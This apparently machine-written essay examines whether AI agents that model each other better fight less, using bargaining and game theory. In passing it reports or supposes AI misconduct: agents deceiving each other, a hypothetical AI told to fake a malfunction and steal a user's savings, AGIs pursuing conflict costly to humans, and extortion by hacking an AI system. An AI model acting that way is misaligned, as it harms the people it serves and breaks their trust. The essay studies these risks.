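# Does better modelling of other agents reduce or increase costly conflict among AI systems?

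## What better modelling of another agent means, and what counts as costly conflict

To model another agent is to estimate its strength, values, beliefs, dispositions or next action. Costly conflict is an outcome that every party likes less than another they could have reached, such as a lawsuit whose fees use up the sum in dispute, or a sale that falls through although buyer and seller both wanted it. Political scientists and economists explain many wars, strikes and lawsuits by what each side does not know about the other. On that account, AI systems that model one another well should fight less. But an agent can also use this knowledge to pick the target most likely to give in to a threat, or to attack a rival before it grows stronger. Whether better modelling reduces costly conflict therefore depends on what the agents learn about each other, which of them learns it, how accurately, and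 whether each knows how much the other knows.

The relevant systems today are agents that negotiate, compete or act for rival owners. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of advanced agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to military commanders, though such groups are relatively rare. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), from the trade outlet PYMNTS, describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts for companies. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Claude's developer, Anthropic, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees without human intervention. In the run that counted, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

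People have not settled how much authority such agents should have. In *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), a post about its own demonstration system, the technology company Cognizant says that people do not yet trust agents to negotiate binding prices. Its system instead uses a fixed program between buyer and seller to negotiate them. Looking further ahead, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* why artificial general intelligences, systems with broad abilities at or above the human level, would behave in a way that leaves all of them worse off.

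### Value destroyed and value moved

Clifton and colleagues define costly conflict much as above: all the agents involved prefer some other outcome to the one that came about. Hammond and colleagues use a slightly broader definition. When the parties' interests partly overlap and partly clash, they count any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one party could have gained without making any other party worse off. The two definitions are nearly equivalent when the parties can pay each other, because a party that gains can share the gain with the rest.

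Either way, a definition of costly conflict has to specify whose preferences determine the cost. When an agent bargains for an owner, a conflict that ruins the owner may not be costly to the agent. Clifton and colleagues treat this possibility as a separate danger, in which AGIs wage conflict that is costly by human standards but not by their own. Modelling the opponent better would not give such agents a reason to stop.

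Losing a share of a prize differs from costly conflict. A party that gets 30% may have bargained badly, but if the other party gets the remaining 70%, no other split would be better for both. Extortion shows the difference most clearly. It is a demand backed by the threat of a harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to inflict. Hammond and colleagues give the example of hacking an AI system that works for someone in order to limit the system's resources. Suppose an attacker threatens to disable a firm's system unless the firm pays 4. If the attacker carried out the threat, the firm would lose 10 and the attacker would lose 1 in effort and risk. If the firm pays, the 4 only moves from the firm to the attacker. If the firm refuses and the attacker goes ahead, they lose 11 between them and nobody gains it. Both would have preferred that the firm pay or that the attacker give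 up.

Whether better modelling makes things worse can therefore depend on whether we count victims or destruction. If attackers learn to tell which firms will pay, and leave the others alone, extortion becomes more profitable and probably more common, but destruction falls because attackers threaten fewer firms that would refuse. Successful extortion still causes some waste, since it drives other firms to spend on defences they would not need if there were no threats.

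### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gives the standard account of why fighting is a puzzle. Two agents, A and B, can agree on how to split a prize worth 1, or they can fight for all of it. A would win the fight with probability 0.6, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins.

Fighting is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A on average, and 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. These are their reservation values, the smallest shares they would accept rather than fight. Since B would accept no less than 0.3, A can have at most 0.7. Any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both than fighting, and these settlements make up the bargaining range.

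In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, here 0.2, which is the total a fight would destroy. A change in relative strength moves the range but doesn't change its width. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9. B would have to settle for less, but there would be just as much room for a deal, so unequal power does not by itself give either side a reason to fight.

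Fearon's argument assumes that there is some true probability that A wins, even if the parties estimate it differently, that neither side is risk-seeking, and that the prize is divisible. The parties can use a lottery to share a prize that can't be split, such as a throne or an exclusive licence. A draw that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6 is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is 0.1 more for each than fighting. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have apparently allocated construction contracts by lottery to avoid wars among themselves.

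A and B may fight because of private information, which is something that affects the bargain and that only one party knows, such as how much a fight would harm it. Each side has a motive to misstate such facts to get better terms. They may also fight because of a commitment problem, where a deal exists but a party cannot bind itself to keep its side. Powell (2006) traces several problems of this kind to large, rapid shifts in power. A third possible cause is incompatible demands. If A insists on 0.65 and B on 0.45, each demand lies inside the range, but together they come to 1.1. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) raises the concern that AI systems acting for people will make incompatible demands because they follow clashing norms about what a fair split is.

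Better modelling is most directly relevant to problems of private information. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) cites work in which reasoning about the opponent eased information problems among AI agents, though it adds that self-interested agents may deceive each other about what they have observed. Better modelling helps less with commitment problems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes a game in which both players already know everything relevant and still fail to cooperate. Understanding each other better would not help them, but it would help if one player could make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does.

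### What an agent can learn about another

Researchers mean different things by improving an agent's model of its opponent. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) divides the skill into inferring what the counterpart values and anticipating how it will respond to a proposal. The researchers trained a small language model on worked examples of both, and its negotiating improved. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), a second model helps the agent by studying the negotiation history, summarising how the opponent behaves, and then playing the opponent's part. Neither technique is designed to avoid conflict, and a stronger negotiator may find a deal that is better for everyone or may just take a larger share.

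It helps to separate how well an agent models another agent from what it does with that model. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) treats accuracy as the outcome and leaves out behaviour, because people often act against what they know. For example, a player who knows the best strategy may depart from it out of emotion or habit.

What an agent learns about another matters at least as much as how well it learns it. In each of the ordinary cases below, someone comes to know another party better.

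| What somebody learns about | Everyday case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Two neighbours in a boundary dispute both see the official survey | The one who would lose in court settles |
| Cost tolerance | A landlord finds out that a tenant cannot afford a lawyer | The landlord keeps more of the deposit, and nobody sues |
| Values | Two campers discover that one mainly needs water and the other firewood | Each takes what matters more to them |
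| Disposition to give in | A child works out which parent yields to tantrums | That parent gets more tantrums |
| Future power | A shopkeeper hears that a small rival will double in size next year | The shopkeeper starts a price war now |
| Code | Drivers learn that a self-driving car always brakes for anyone who cuts in | They cut in |

Current AI agents tend to give in under pressure, and an opponent could well learn this. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) had models split resources with a partner to find the split worth the most to both sides combined. Frontier models found it in every run when they worked alone and could see both sides' needs, and in 84% of runs with an ordinary partner. When the partner pushed, used guilt and threatened to walk away, the figure dropped to 14%. In one task about camping supplies, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 proposed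 the best possible split, worth 39 points, then gave way to a threat and accepted one worth 37. The pair lost two points even though nobody carried out a threat. A partner who knew of this weakness would also have good reason to threaten again.

### Who learns it, how accurately, and who knows that they know

Modelling can be mutual or one-sided, with only one party understanding the other well. In *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), Cognizant gives the example of a holiday package for which the buyer will pay at most $1,000 and the seller will take no less than $910. Cognizant's program knows both limits and sets the price halfway, at $955. If only the seller knew the other's limit, it could ask $999, and if only the buyer did, it could offer $911. The sale goes through in all three cases, and only the division of the $90 between the limits changes.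 The company therefore warns that an agent built on a language model might reveal its owner's limit.

Anthropic saw something like this one-sided advantage in its marketplace. In parallel runs, it gave some employees Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, and others the much smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. People rated the deals that Opus and Haiku made for them as equally fair. Opus is better than Haiku at many things, so the experiment cannot show that better modelling of the other side produced the price gap. Opus users also closed about two more deals each, so greater skill seems to have produced some extra trade as well as better prices.

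Accuracy matters because errors can close the bargaining range, as when two people in a lawsuit get different odds from their lawyers. With the numbers used earlier, A correctly puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and wants at least 0.5. B wrongly puts A's chance at 0.3, values the fight at 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and will leave A no more than 0.4, so no settlement satisfies both. The range disappears once their estimates of A's chance differ by more than the combined cost of fighting, which is 0.2. Partly correcting B's error can restore it. If B raises its estimate to 0.45, the gap shrinks to 0.15, and both sides would accept a share for A between 0.5 and 0.55.

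A fairly good model can also do more harm than none if the agent relies on it too heavily. Suppose A estimates that B will concede at most 0.72, when B's limit is really 0.7, and demands 0.71. The result is a fight, whereas a more ignorant A that proposed 0.6 would have got a deal. Gurney cites simulations by de Weerd and colleagues in which reasoning about what others think you think helped in unpredictable negotiations but did harm in simpler ones. It is uncertain how good the models of advanced AI systems will be. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* expects information failures between humans and AIs in particular, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret.

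The last variable is common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when each party knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Suppose a homeowner would accept $300,000, and a buyer who would pay $320,000 has heard the owner's figure from a neighbour. The buyer offers $300,000. The owner doesn't know that the buyer has heard the figure, takes the offer for an opening bid, and holds out for more. The buyer is sure that the owner is bluffing and refuses to raise the offer. The sale may collapse even though the buyer's information is correct. If the neighbour had stated the figure in front of them both, the owner would have seen that bluffing was pointless.

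AI negotiators can overestimate how much the other side sees. *Mind or Message?* (2026) tests for this by freezing the transcripts of finished negotiations between language-model agents, then questioning the agents about their partners. When an agent's answer matched its own true top priority, the researchers took this as a sign that the agent had assumed its partner could see that priority. An agent that assumes this will expect its partner to understand its refusals, when the partner may well take them for bluffs.

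## Theory: how private information leads to fighting

An agent may mistake a refusal for a bluff because negotiators often bluff. Bluffing is central to Fearon's main explanation of war. He argues that two rational sides would not fight out of ignorance alone, since each could ask the other for what it needs to know. They must also have a reason to hide the truth or lie.

### Why uncertainty is not enough

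Fearon starts from the historian Geoffrey Blainey's popular explanation that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Such a disagreement can close the bargaining range, as it did when B misjudged A's chance of winning. But rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if their estimates differ, at least one must know something the other doesn't. Both should realise this and distrust their own estimates. If they shared what they know, they could agree on the odds and find a split that both prefer to fighting.

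The same puzzle arises when two sides agree on who would win but one doesn't know how much the other minds fighting. In 1914, German leaders could have avoided a terrible mistake by learning whether Russia would fight for Serbia. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austria threatening Serbia or taking military measures against it. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to give such a warning whether or not it meant to fight. Three days before the warning, the German Secretary of State, Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

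A side can also gain by hiding its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had a far better intelligence service and a clear picture of Russian forces in the region. It also knew how much its own army had improved, which most Europeans did not. According to Fearon, almost all historians who have studied the case carefully think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might have stopped working. Japan's good model of Russia did not prevent the war, because Russia was the side that needed a better model and Japan could not safely provide it.

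### A gamble in numbers

The two agents are the same as in the previous section, except that A doesn't know how much B loses by fighting. A still wins a fight with probability 0.6 and loses 0.1 by fighting. B is either tough and loses only 0.05, or weak and loses 0.3. B knows which it is, and A thinks the two equally likely. A makes a single demand, and B accepts it or fights.

Fighting is worth 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 to a tough B and 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 to a weak one. A tough B will therefore accept a demand of up to 0.65, and a weak B up to 0.90. A's only sensible demands are 0.65 and 0.90, because a tough B would refuse anything in between and a weak B would accept more.

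| A's demand | If B is tough | If B is weak | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | B accepts, A gets 0.65 | B accepts, A gets 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | B fights, A gets 0.50 | B accepts, A gets 0.90 | 0.70 |

A demands 0.90 because that gives it more on average, even though it leads to a fight half the time. Each fight destroys 0.15, so the average loss is 0.075. A and B agree throughout that A would win with probability 0.6, so Blainey was wrong to think that sides that agree on their relative strength are very unlikely to fight.

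Letting B speak first wouldn't help. If A demanded less from a B that called itself tough, a weak B would also call itself tough, and A would learn nothing from the claim. Fearon proves that in this kind of model, announcements that B loses nothing by making change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, as long as A does not choose its demand at random. B would have to back its claim with something that a weak B would be unwilling to do. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops, signing alliances and staking a leader's standing at home on a threat. Such signals can make war more likely, because a tough B often differs from a weak one in its willingness to risk war.

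In this example, a weak B would gain 0.25 by passing for tough, so a convincing signal would have to reduce a weak B's payoff by at least that much. But a tough B has no reason to give up anything to send one, because it gets 0.35 whether A recognises it and asks for 0.65 or, on average, A doesn't and they fight.

If A knew whether B was tough or weak, it would demand 0.65 from a tough B and 0.90 from a weak one, and they would never fight. A's average payoff would rise from 0.70 to 0.775. B would still get exactly its reservation value, as it did when A gambled, so A would get everything saved by not fighting.

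The result changes if A starts out thinking that B is more likely to be tough. Let *q* be the probability A gives to a tough B. Demanding 0.90 gives A an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.4*q*, which is more than the 0.65 it can get safely only if *q* is below 0.625. Above that, A demands 0.65 and nobody fights. A weak B then keeps 0.35 when it would have settled for 0.1. The extra 0.25 is its information rent, which it gains because A cannot tell that it is weak. Learning B's type would prevent no fights in this case, and would only let A take that 0.25 from a weak B. Better modelling of B therefore prevents conflict only when A would otherwise have risked it. This assumes that A learns B's type for certain, since imperfect signals can have other effects.

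Even in this simple case, someone who knows only what A knows can't predict whether a particular dispute will end in a fight. Fearon accepts that states always have private information and motives to misrepresent it, so these alone cannot explain why one dispute leads to war and another doesn't. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further, arguing that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining an individual war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

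### When no procedure can guarantee a deal

A could have avoided every fight in the example by asking for 0.65. But the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that in some bargains, no procedure ensures that the parties reach every deal that would benefit both sides. Fearon cites this paper when he suggests that private information may be harder to overcome where the bargaining range is small.

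Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one item. Each party knows only its own value for the item, and knowing one value gives no clue to the other. Each value can fall anywhere within a range, and the two ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not benefit both parties. Each party cares only about its expected gain and can walk away, and no outsider puts money into the deal. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

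Suppose a used bicycle could be worth anything from $0 to $100 to its seller and to a potential buyer, with every value equally likely. Each writes down a price, and if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade halfway between. If the bicycle is worth $40 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, the seller asks for more than $40 and the buyer bids less than $60, since each hopes for a better price. In one equilibrium, where each responds as well as possible to the other's pricing strategy, the seller asks about $52 and the buyer bids about $48, so they miss a sale that would have been worth $20 to them together. In that equilibrium, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25, which happens about 28% of the time, although a sale would benefit both half the time. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure would produce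 larger gains on average.

Giving both sides a reason to be honest takes money. The buyer and seller could agree that, if they trade, the buyer pays the value the seller states and the seller receives the value the buyer states. Neither could then improve its own price by lying, and they would trade whenever the buyer's value was higher than the seller's. But if the seller's value were $40 and the buyer's $60, the buyer would pay $40 and the seller would receive $60, so someone else would have to supply the missing $20.

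Better modelling can remove the problem by removing the private information. It would be enough for one side to model the other, as with the holiday package, if the informed side could make a final offer. The problem also disappears if both sides know from the start of a deal they would both accept. If every possible seller would take $40 and every possible buyer would pay $60, they could always trade at $50.

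The earlier gamble is like this last case, because every possible B would do better by giving A a share of 0.65 than by fighting. Private information about strength is a harder problem because what one side knows about its own army also affects what the other can expect from a war. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) cite their result that, in some cases, no procedure can guarantee peace if one country can start a war by itself.

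### The dispute over mutual optimism

Fey and Ramsay mainly argue against Blainey's idea that two sides may fight because both expect to do well. They illustrate their objection with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, whoever rolled the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

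Alice and Bob should each treat the other's willingness to play as a sign that the other's number is high. Alice might think that a 4 is good enough, since it beats three of Bob's possible numbers and loses to two. But Bob can reason in the same way, so he would agree to play only with a 4 or more, and against those numbers her 4 can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob works this out too, which makes a 5 a bad bet. Even a 6 can then only tie with another 6 and lose the fee, so neither ever plays.

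Their general proof uses the same logic. Averaged over all the circumstances in which two countries end up at war, their chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the shares they would get from a settlement. If both preferred war, their chances minus the costs of fighting would have to add up to at least as much as their shares, so 1 minus the costs would be at least 1, which is impossible. The proof assumes a common prior, meaning that the two sides would hold the same beliefs if neither had any private information. It also assumes that both know when war is about to happen and that each can insist on a settlement, so they fight only if both choose to. Fey and Ramsay show that the result still holds under some kinds of poor reasoning, such as ignoring bad news.

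In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar argue against the assumption that either side can insist on a settlement. In a real crisis, they argue, a country cannot impose peace on an opponent that would do better by fighting. To show what would follow if it could, they suppose that a country satisfied with the status quo can reopen talks whenever its dissatisfied rival refuses an offer and chooses war. The satisfied country then never has to concede anything, and its rival is left with less than it could expect from fighting.

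In the model they prefer, one country makes an offer and the other can refuse it and fight. War happens exactly when both are optimistic. The first country thinks its opponent is probably weak and makes a low offer, which the opponent refuses because it is actually strong.

Fey and Ramsay had objected that such a refusal would end the first country's optimism. The country would realise that its opponent was strong and want to raise its offer, but the rules of the game don't allow it to. That is true when the opponent can be only weak or strong. Slantchev and Tarar answer by adding a third, moderate type. In a version of their example, the opponent is equally likely to win with probability 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The three types will accept shares of 0.15, 0.40 and 0.65. The first country does best on average by offering 0.15. If the opponent refuses, it must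 be moderate or strong, with equal probability. Offering 0.65 would then guarantee peace and leave the first country 0.35. Offering 0.40 would leave it 0.375 on average, even though a strong opponent would fight, so the first country would still choose to risk war after learning from the refusal.

Fey and Ramsay returned to the question in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), arguing that when either side can start a war, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. They partly disagree with Slantchev and Tarar about what optimism means. For Fey and Ramsay, a country is optimistic if it expects more from war than from a settlement. For Slantchev and Tarar, it is enough that the country is confident of facing a weak opponent and so risks a low offer. In the gamble between A and B, A expects only 0.5 from a fight and could have had 0.65 for certain, so it is not optimistic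 in Fey and Ramsay's sense, yet it fights half the time.

Fey and Ramsay give good reason to doubt that two rational agents would both agree to a fight, each expecting to win. But an AI agent can file a lawsuit, launch a cyberattack or walk away from a sale without its opponent's consent. In those cases Slantchev and Tarar's model is more realistic, and private information can still lead to conflict.

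### Would sufficiently rational agents ever fight?

Some people make the bolder claim that two advanced AI agents, if rational enough, will agree on the likely result of a war, divide the prize to match, and avoid the losses from fighting. If one agent had a 60% chance of winning, it would get about 60% of the prize.

This assumes that rational agents will come to agree on the odds. They may not if they start from different priors or reason imperfectly about a complicated conflict. Fearon thinks limits on reasoning may explain more disagreements about relative power than private information does. If private information were often the cause, leaders should take an opponent's stubbornness as evidence that they were less likely to win than they had thought. He knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned this way. AI systems may reason better than human leaders, but greater capability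 would not make their reasoning perfect.

Disagreement about the odds would matter less if the agents could hold a harmless contest and accept the result. In the earlier case where A and B disagreed, a real fight was worth 0.5 to A and 0.6 to B by their own estimates, so no fixed split satisfied both. If they simulated the fight and gave the winner the whole prize, each would avoid the 0.1 loss from fighting, making the simulation worth 0.6 to A and 0.7 to B. Both would prefer this to a real fight, but they would have to trust the simulation, and the loser would have to hand over the prize.

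A trustworthy simulation requires accurate information about both agents, which rational agents might not supply. A weak B would lose 0.25 by revealing its weakness to a cautious A. An agent that demonstrates a secret weapon may lose its advantage, and one that shows its source code has to prove that it runs on that code. B could promise A a larger share if a trusted procedure confirmed that A had a hidden advantage. But A would reveal something by asking for the check, and B might use the warning to prepare. Agents might ease this problem by making disclosure conditional, an option that DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) model in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*.

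The agents must also agree on which deal to make. Splitting 0.6 to 0.4 matches the odds of victory but does not reflect who would suffer more from a fight. Agent A could point out that a weak B would accept 0.1, while B could insist that only the odds should count. Both might be rational and still hold out for incompatible shares.

The claim is much more plausible for agents that can verify what they tell each other, bind themselves to a deal and agree on how to divide the gains. Being rational does not guarantee that agents can do these things. Perhaps any sufficiently advanced agent would find ways to do them, since it would benefit, but that is a prediction about what agents will be able to build.

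### Private information among AI systems

Clifton and colleagues see reasons for optimism on this point. An AGI might copy itself and let another AGI inspect the copy until the other is satisfied about what commitments the first has made. Two AGIs might also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, and people and governments can't do either of these things. Clifton and colleagues distinguish the causes of conflict that these abilities could remove from those that would remain, and the table gives examples of each.

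| Cause of conflict | Example | Would disclosure and binding commitments be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | A supplier's agent hides how badly it needs an order, and the buyer's agent asks for too large a discount | They could be, if the agents can verify what they disclose |
| Inability to commit | Two agents would both gain from a truce, but neither can guarantee to keep it | They could be, if the agents can bind themselves |
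| Miscoordination | Two agents each commit to taking 60% before hearing the other's demand | No |
| Conflict-seeking preferences | An agent values its rival's losses for their own sake | No |

Clifton and colleagues expect obstacles even where disclosure and commitment could be enough to prevent fighting. Early in the development of AGI, competition may make it risky to adopt the tools that would allow cooperation, because an agent that spends time making itself easier to inspect may fall behind a rival that doesn't. There may also be basic computational limits on how well one agent can verify another.

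Hammond and colleagues apply the same concern to a wider range of AI systems. They list differences in what agents know as one of seven risk factors for groups of agents, and say these differences can lead to miscoordination, deception and conflict. They think the basic problem is not specific to AI, but that it may take new forms in AI systems and have new remedies. They also warn that making each agent faithful to its owner will not prevent conflict when the owners' interests diverge. A faithful agent inherits its owner's reasons to bluff, for instance about the most the owner would pay. The research directions Hammond and colleagues suggest include truthful AI and ways for individual agents to reveal information.

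An AI system's strength may also be harder to judge than an army's. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein points out that nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of winning a conflict. Armies mostly use weapons that others have used before, often against opponents they have already fought. A conflict with AI systems might take place largely online, with no past cases to learn from, and the systems might behave differently than in testing.

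Goldstein writes about war between AIs and humans, and only some of his reasons apply to conflict between AI systems. Two AIs would both run on silicon, and they would probably make decisions at more similar speeds than an AI and a human would. Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree partly because they analyse evidence differently, but two AIs built from the same underlying model might analyse it in similar ways. Two AIs would still lack a record of past conflicts, and each might behave unpredictably in a new situation.

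Goldstein also recognises that two sides can agree on the odds of a conflict even when its outcome is hard to predict. If neither system knows who would win, both may put the odds at even and divide the prize evenly. The danger is greater when one system knows more than the other, for instance because its developer has privately tested its abilities. Goldstein adds that bluffing may have a larger effect than usual when outsiders know so little about what AI systems can do. A system with strong private test results would then struggle to prove that it wasn't bluffing.

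## Theory: when more information leaves the players worse off

A person who decides alone never expects to lose from free information. A farmer who sees a rain forecast before choosing when to harvest can act on it if it helps and ignore it if it doesn't. The statistician David Blackwell proved in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) that one source of information is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker exactly when adding noise to the first can produce the second.

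Agents may act differently when they expect a rival to know more, and their reaction can harm the rival more than the information helps it. A farmer who reads a weather forecast doesn't face this problem, because reading it has no effect on the rain.

Jack Hirshleifer gave the classic case in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). Information that arrives before people have insured themselves can make the insurance impossible. Suppose two farms each have a crop worth 100, and hail will destroy one of the crops, with equal odds for each. If the farmers agree beforehand to share the surviving crop, each gets 50. If a perfect forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer whose crop will survive refuses to share, and so gets 100 while the other gets nothing. If each farmer values money by its square root, a common way to represent dislike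 of risk, an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth only as much as a certain 25. Before the forecast comes out, each farmer would therefore pay up to 25 to prevent its publication.

Both farmers learn the same accurate fact, and each knows that the other has learned it, so one-sided modelling doesn't explain the loss. They lose out because the forecast came before they had signed an agreement. An agreement signed a day earlier would still have held. The result is not a costly conflict, because once the forecast is out, no other outcome is better for both farmers.

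*Positive Value of Information in Games* (2003), by Bassan, Gossner, Scarsini and Zamir, gives a condition under which more information need not leave any player worse off. The condition is that, given the better information, one combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other. The players can then reach that combination in equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives any of them more. Two ambulance crews looking for the same patient meet this condition, but two agents dividing a prize do not, because a better split for one is worse for the other. Bassan and his colleagues also show that whenever no single combination is best for everyone, they can construct a game with the same possible payoffs in which some player would prefer less information.

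In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, extra information is also safe for the player who gets it. That player can still play as it would have without the information, which guarantees it the same minimum payoff however the opponent reacts. But a zero-sum game has no costly conflict to avoid, since no outcome is worse for both sides than another.

### A signal that is usually right

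In the earlier bargain between A and B, A could demand 0.65, which any B would accept, or gamble on 0.90, which only a weak B would accept. A does better on average by gambling only if the chance that B is weak is above 37.5%. If only 30% of Bs are weak, A demands 0.65 and nobody fights.

Next, give A a signal of B's type that is right with probability *a*, whichever type B is. When the signal indicates a weak B, the chance that B really is weak is

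0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7(1 − *a*)).

After a signal of weakness, the probability that B is weak exceeds 0.375 if the signal's accuracy, *a*, exceeds 0.583. If the signal is less accurate than that, A ignores it and keeps demanding 0.65. If it is more accurate, A demands 0.90 whenever the signal indicates weakness, and they fight whenever the signal is wrong about a tough B, which happens in 0.7(1 − *a*) of all cases.

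| Accuracy of the signal | Fights | A's average | B's average | Destroyed by fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 58% | None | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0 |
| Just above 58% | 29% | 0.650 | 0.306 | 0.044 |
| 80% | 14% | 0.689 | 0.290 | 0.021 |
| 100% | None | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0 |

A's payoff never falls as its signal becomes more accurate, and it rises steadily once accuracy exceeds 58%. Just above that threshold, though, A gains almost nothing, and nearly all of B's loss is wasted on fighting. Only a perfect signal restores the peace that existed when A had no information.

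The result reverses if half of all Bs are weak, as in the original gamble. Without a signal, A fights half the time. Once the signal is more than 62.5% accurate, A trusts it enough to avoid fighting a B that looks tough. Fights then drop to about 19% of encounters and keep falling as accuracy improves. The same improvement in A's model therefore prevents fights when A would otherwise have been reckless, though it causes them when A would have been cautious.

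Letting B model A as well would not help, because a tough B would still have no reason to give up anything to prove that it is tough. Letting B make the final offer would help, because B would offer A 0.5, which is what A expects from a fight, and A would accept regardless of what it believed about B.

*Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard, 2016) includes a chapter, written with Thomas Jensen, on this problem with three types of opponent. They find that making a signal more accurate can at some point raise the risk of war, even when the risk starts at the highest level their model allows. For example, suppose A wins with probability 0.6 and loses 0.1 by fighting, while B's loss is equally likely to be 0.02, 0.04 or 0.30. If the signal picks B's type at random, it is right a third of the time, and A demands 0.90 and fights two-thirds of the time. Once accuracy passes 40%, A demands 0.90 only when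 the signal indicates the highest loss, and otherwise demands a safe 0.62. Fights fall to 20% of cases, and then to just under 10% as accuracy approaches 71%. At that point A starts demanding 0.64 when the signal indicates the middle loss, and fights jump to 14%.

Balsgaard and Jensen explain that a side with a better signal makes fewer mistakes but is more confident in those it does make. In their model, A is perfectly rational, and its confidence is justified on average. They contrast this with William Reed's (2003) work, in which more precise information always made war less likely. Reed held a state's average estimate fixed and shrank only the spread around it. This works well for comparing different crises, but within a single crisis new information usually moves the estimate itself.

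### Paying to simulate the other player

An AI agent could model another directly by running a copy of it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to do this and so learn exactly what the other will do. The other player can't simulate the first, and either can't tell whether it is in a simulation or can't act on that knowledge.

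In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If the system cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble might have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Alice expects this and declines, so neither she nor Bobble earns anything.

Bobble then shares enough source code for Alice to hire a programmer, who can simulate the system for $7,000. This creates an equilibrium in which Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly. If she trusts blindly, she makes 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250 on average. If she simulates, she avoids every theft but pays the fee, so she averages 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000, which is also $16,250. Bobble makes $25,000 by cooperating and the same on average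 by cheating, since cheating gives it a one-in-six chance at $150,000. Neither can do better by changing its strategy, and both do better than when Alice walked away.

If simulating cost less, Alice would still do it five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cheating and cooperating, and Bobble's payoffs wouldn't change. Instead, Bobble would cheat less. At a cost of $1,000, it would cheat only 1% of the time.

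Kovařík and colleagues prove that this works in a whole class of games, which they call generalised trust games. In these games, both players would do strictly better than in any equilibrium without simulation if the player who can be simulated could publicly commit to one action. If simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, such a game has an equilibrium in which the simulator sometimes simulates and both players do better than in any equilibrium without simulation. (The proof excludes games in which the simulator has several equally good replies that give the other player different payoffs.) The theorem does not guarantee that the players will find this equilibrium. Alice and Bobble may stay in the old one, where she expects to be cheated and does not simulate.

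One-sided simulation is enough here because only Alice has reason to be afraid. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so a player would cheat even if its simulation showed that its partner would cooperate. Simulation could help there only if each player's choice depended on the other's, which is possible for programs that read each other's code.

### Losing a project to a password

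In another of their examples, the ability to simulate harms both players. One player proposes that the two found a startup, which will succeed and bring each of them 100. The second player keeps the profit in an account and picks a four-letter password for it. The first player can leave the account alone or guess the password once. A correct guess gives the first player 200 and the second −10, while a wrong guess sends the first player to jail, for a payoff of −999.

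There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation the first player doesn't guess and the project goes ahead. If simulation is cheap, the first player can perfectly simulate the second's choice of password and steal the money. The second expects this and refuses to join, so both lose the 100 they would have made.

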